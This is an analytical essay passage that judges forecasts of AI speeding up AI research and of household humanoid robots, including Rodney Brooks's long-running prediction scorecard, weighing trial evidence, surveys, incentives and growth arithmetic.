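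Controlled trials have found smaller effects, though on older AI. In a trial in early 2025, open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less. The margins of error for both later estimates included no effect. METR thinks AI did speed up these developers, possibly by much more than it estimated, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

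People's own estimates are higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. They also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the first trial found that it slowed developers down. The trial studied a different group and measured speed rather than value, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's staff surveys too.

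Counting output has its own problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but that doesn't have to mean they do eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR that, on standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though this is only a lower limit.

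AI models' results on tests of invention are less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. This was only one technique, and newer models may do better. But a superhuman researcher needs good ideas as well as fast code, so progress in this ability is important to track. By contrast, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training from a rather vague prompt. That is remarkable, but it doesn't show how often the model could repeat it.

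AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR likewise thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

If AI's contribution to AI research keeps compounding, the forecast dates are very early. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 model gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He notes that when growth compounds, a small difference in the rate can change the date substantially.

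Anthropic gains if investors believe its progress is fast, and it was preparing to sell shares when METR's report came out. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it wants the industry to pause. An early date makes a pause seem more urgent, though the project's members may well want a pause because they believe the date.

This forecast is much better supported than the robot makers' forecasts were. AI already does a large share of the work that has to speed up, and outsiders have measured some of the effect. The rest of the forecast mostly extrapolates from about a year of fast progress, largely at one company, and assumes that AI's weakness at invention will soon disappear.

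### A humanoid in one American home in ten

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes the head of a humanoid robot company as saying that humanoids will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million homes. Barclays' figures imply that only about 1,500 humanoids worldwide went to work outside industry in 2025. Even if all of them had been in American homes, the number would have to grow sixfold every year for five years, about twice the yearly multiple that Cabet needed. Companies would have to deliver nearly 11 million robots in 2030 alone, which would cost about $220 billion at NEO's price.

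Brooks says that no technology has come close to spreading at this rate. By Baer's estimates, home computers multiplied about 86-fold between 1980 and 1984. At sixfold a year, humanoids would multiply about 1,300-fold in four years, roughly 15 times as much. That is a very good reason to doubt the target, but Brooks goes too far when he says the forecasts are "many orders of magnitude" too fast.

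Brooks also lists twelve things that a believer has to accept, including that the robots can't get up after a fall, recharge themselves, or support an elderly person who is walking. The list isn't suited to multiplying the odds of solving each item. An independent 80 percent chance of solving each by 2030 would give only a 7 percent chance of solving all twelve, but several items describe the same weakness, three concern remote operators or doubtful videos, and Arctec's Gemini could already plug itself in to recharge in 1985. The most important items are handling objects and moving safely around people, and a company could fail on either.

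The target also needs a definition. A robot that a remote worker steers through every chore might count as being "in" a household, but it would not be the robot servant buyers have in mind. Most in-person demonstrations have used such an operator.

The speaker sells humanoids, so his prediction is weak evidence of when they will be common. Some of his competitors have made remarks that are worse for business. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, says that humanoids are the right idea but the technology isn't ready. These remarks deserve more weight because a company raising money has a strong incentive not to make them.

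### Brooks's own predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He gave 2028 as the earliest year for a robot that could help an elderly person with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and 2035 for an affordable robot that could get around almost any American home.

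In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more before their dates had arrived and counted six as correct, including the one about elderly people. He reported that nobody had reliably demonstrated any of the tasks. He is probably right, but a strict scorer would wait until 2028.

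Brooks's effort is honest and unusually persistent, and he was right when many people in the industry were not. But "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. Somebody who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every invention would have a perfect score today and would have told us almost nothing. A prediction is more useful if it can prove either too early or too late. Brooks made a few of these, with less success. He expected space tourists to make short flights more than once a week by 2026, but neither company in the business is now flying any.

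In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for technologies that seem to have arrived but depend on hidden human help. His main example is Waymo, whose cars have no driver, but staff can send them instructions, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The distinction is important, and even more so for household humanoids, but he introduced it seven years after making the predictions, and it protects him. In 2018 he had said that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. He still treats that prediction as open, although many of Waymo's passengers would probably say it has already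 failed. It would have been fairer to set in advance a limit on human interventions per journey.

Brooks's newer predictions, which run to 2036, are harder to score. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, but he allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so he could claim success after almost any result. A testable version might be that no robot on sale before 2036 will take a match from a box and light it in under ten seconds, at least 95 times out of 100. Brooks also gives no probabilities, whereas Lifland and colleagues give a range of "35 to 65 percent", which people can judge in 2028.

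Multiplying the odds of separate abilities supports a sceptic who says that a robot needs five things at once, but the same arithmetic weakens the case that nobody will find any way to build it. Suppose there are five independent approaches to a dexterous hand, such as better touch sensors or training on video, and each has only a 20 percent chance of working by 2036. The chance that all of them fail is again 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. A sceptic who doubts each approach should therefore still expect at least one to succeed, unless they all share a flaw. Brooks argues that most of them do, because they lack good data about touch. His forecast depends much more on that argument than on his fifty years in the field.

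He has an interest in the outcome too. His company, Robust AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses and factories, so he gains if customers and investors doubt humanoids. He also has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. Somebody else should therefore score his predictions, as Armstrong and colleagues did for Ray Kurzweil. Their volunteers found Kurzweil's forecasts surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.
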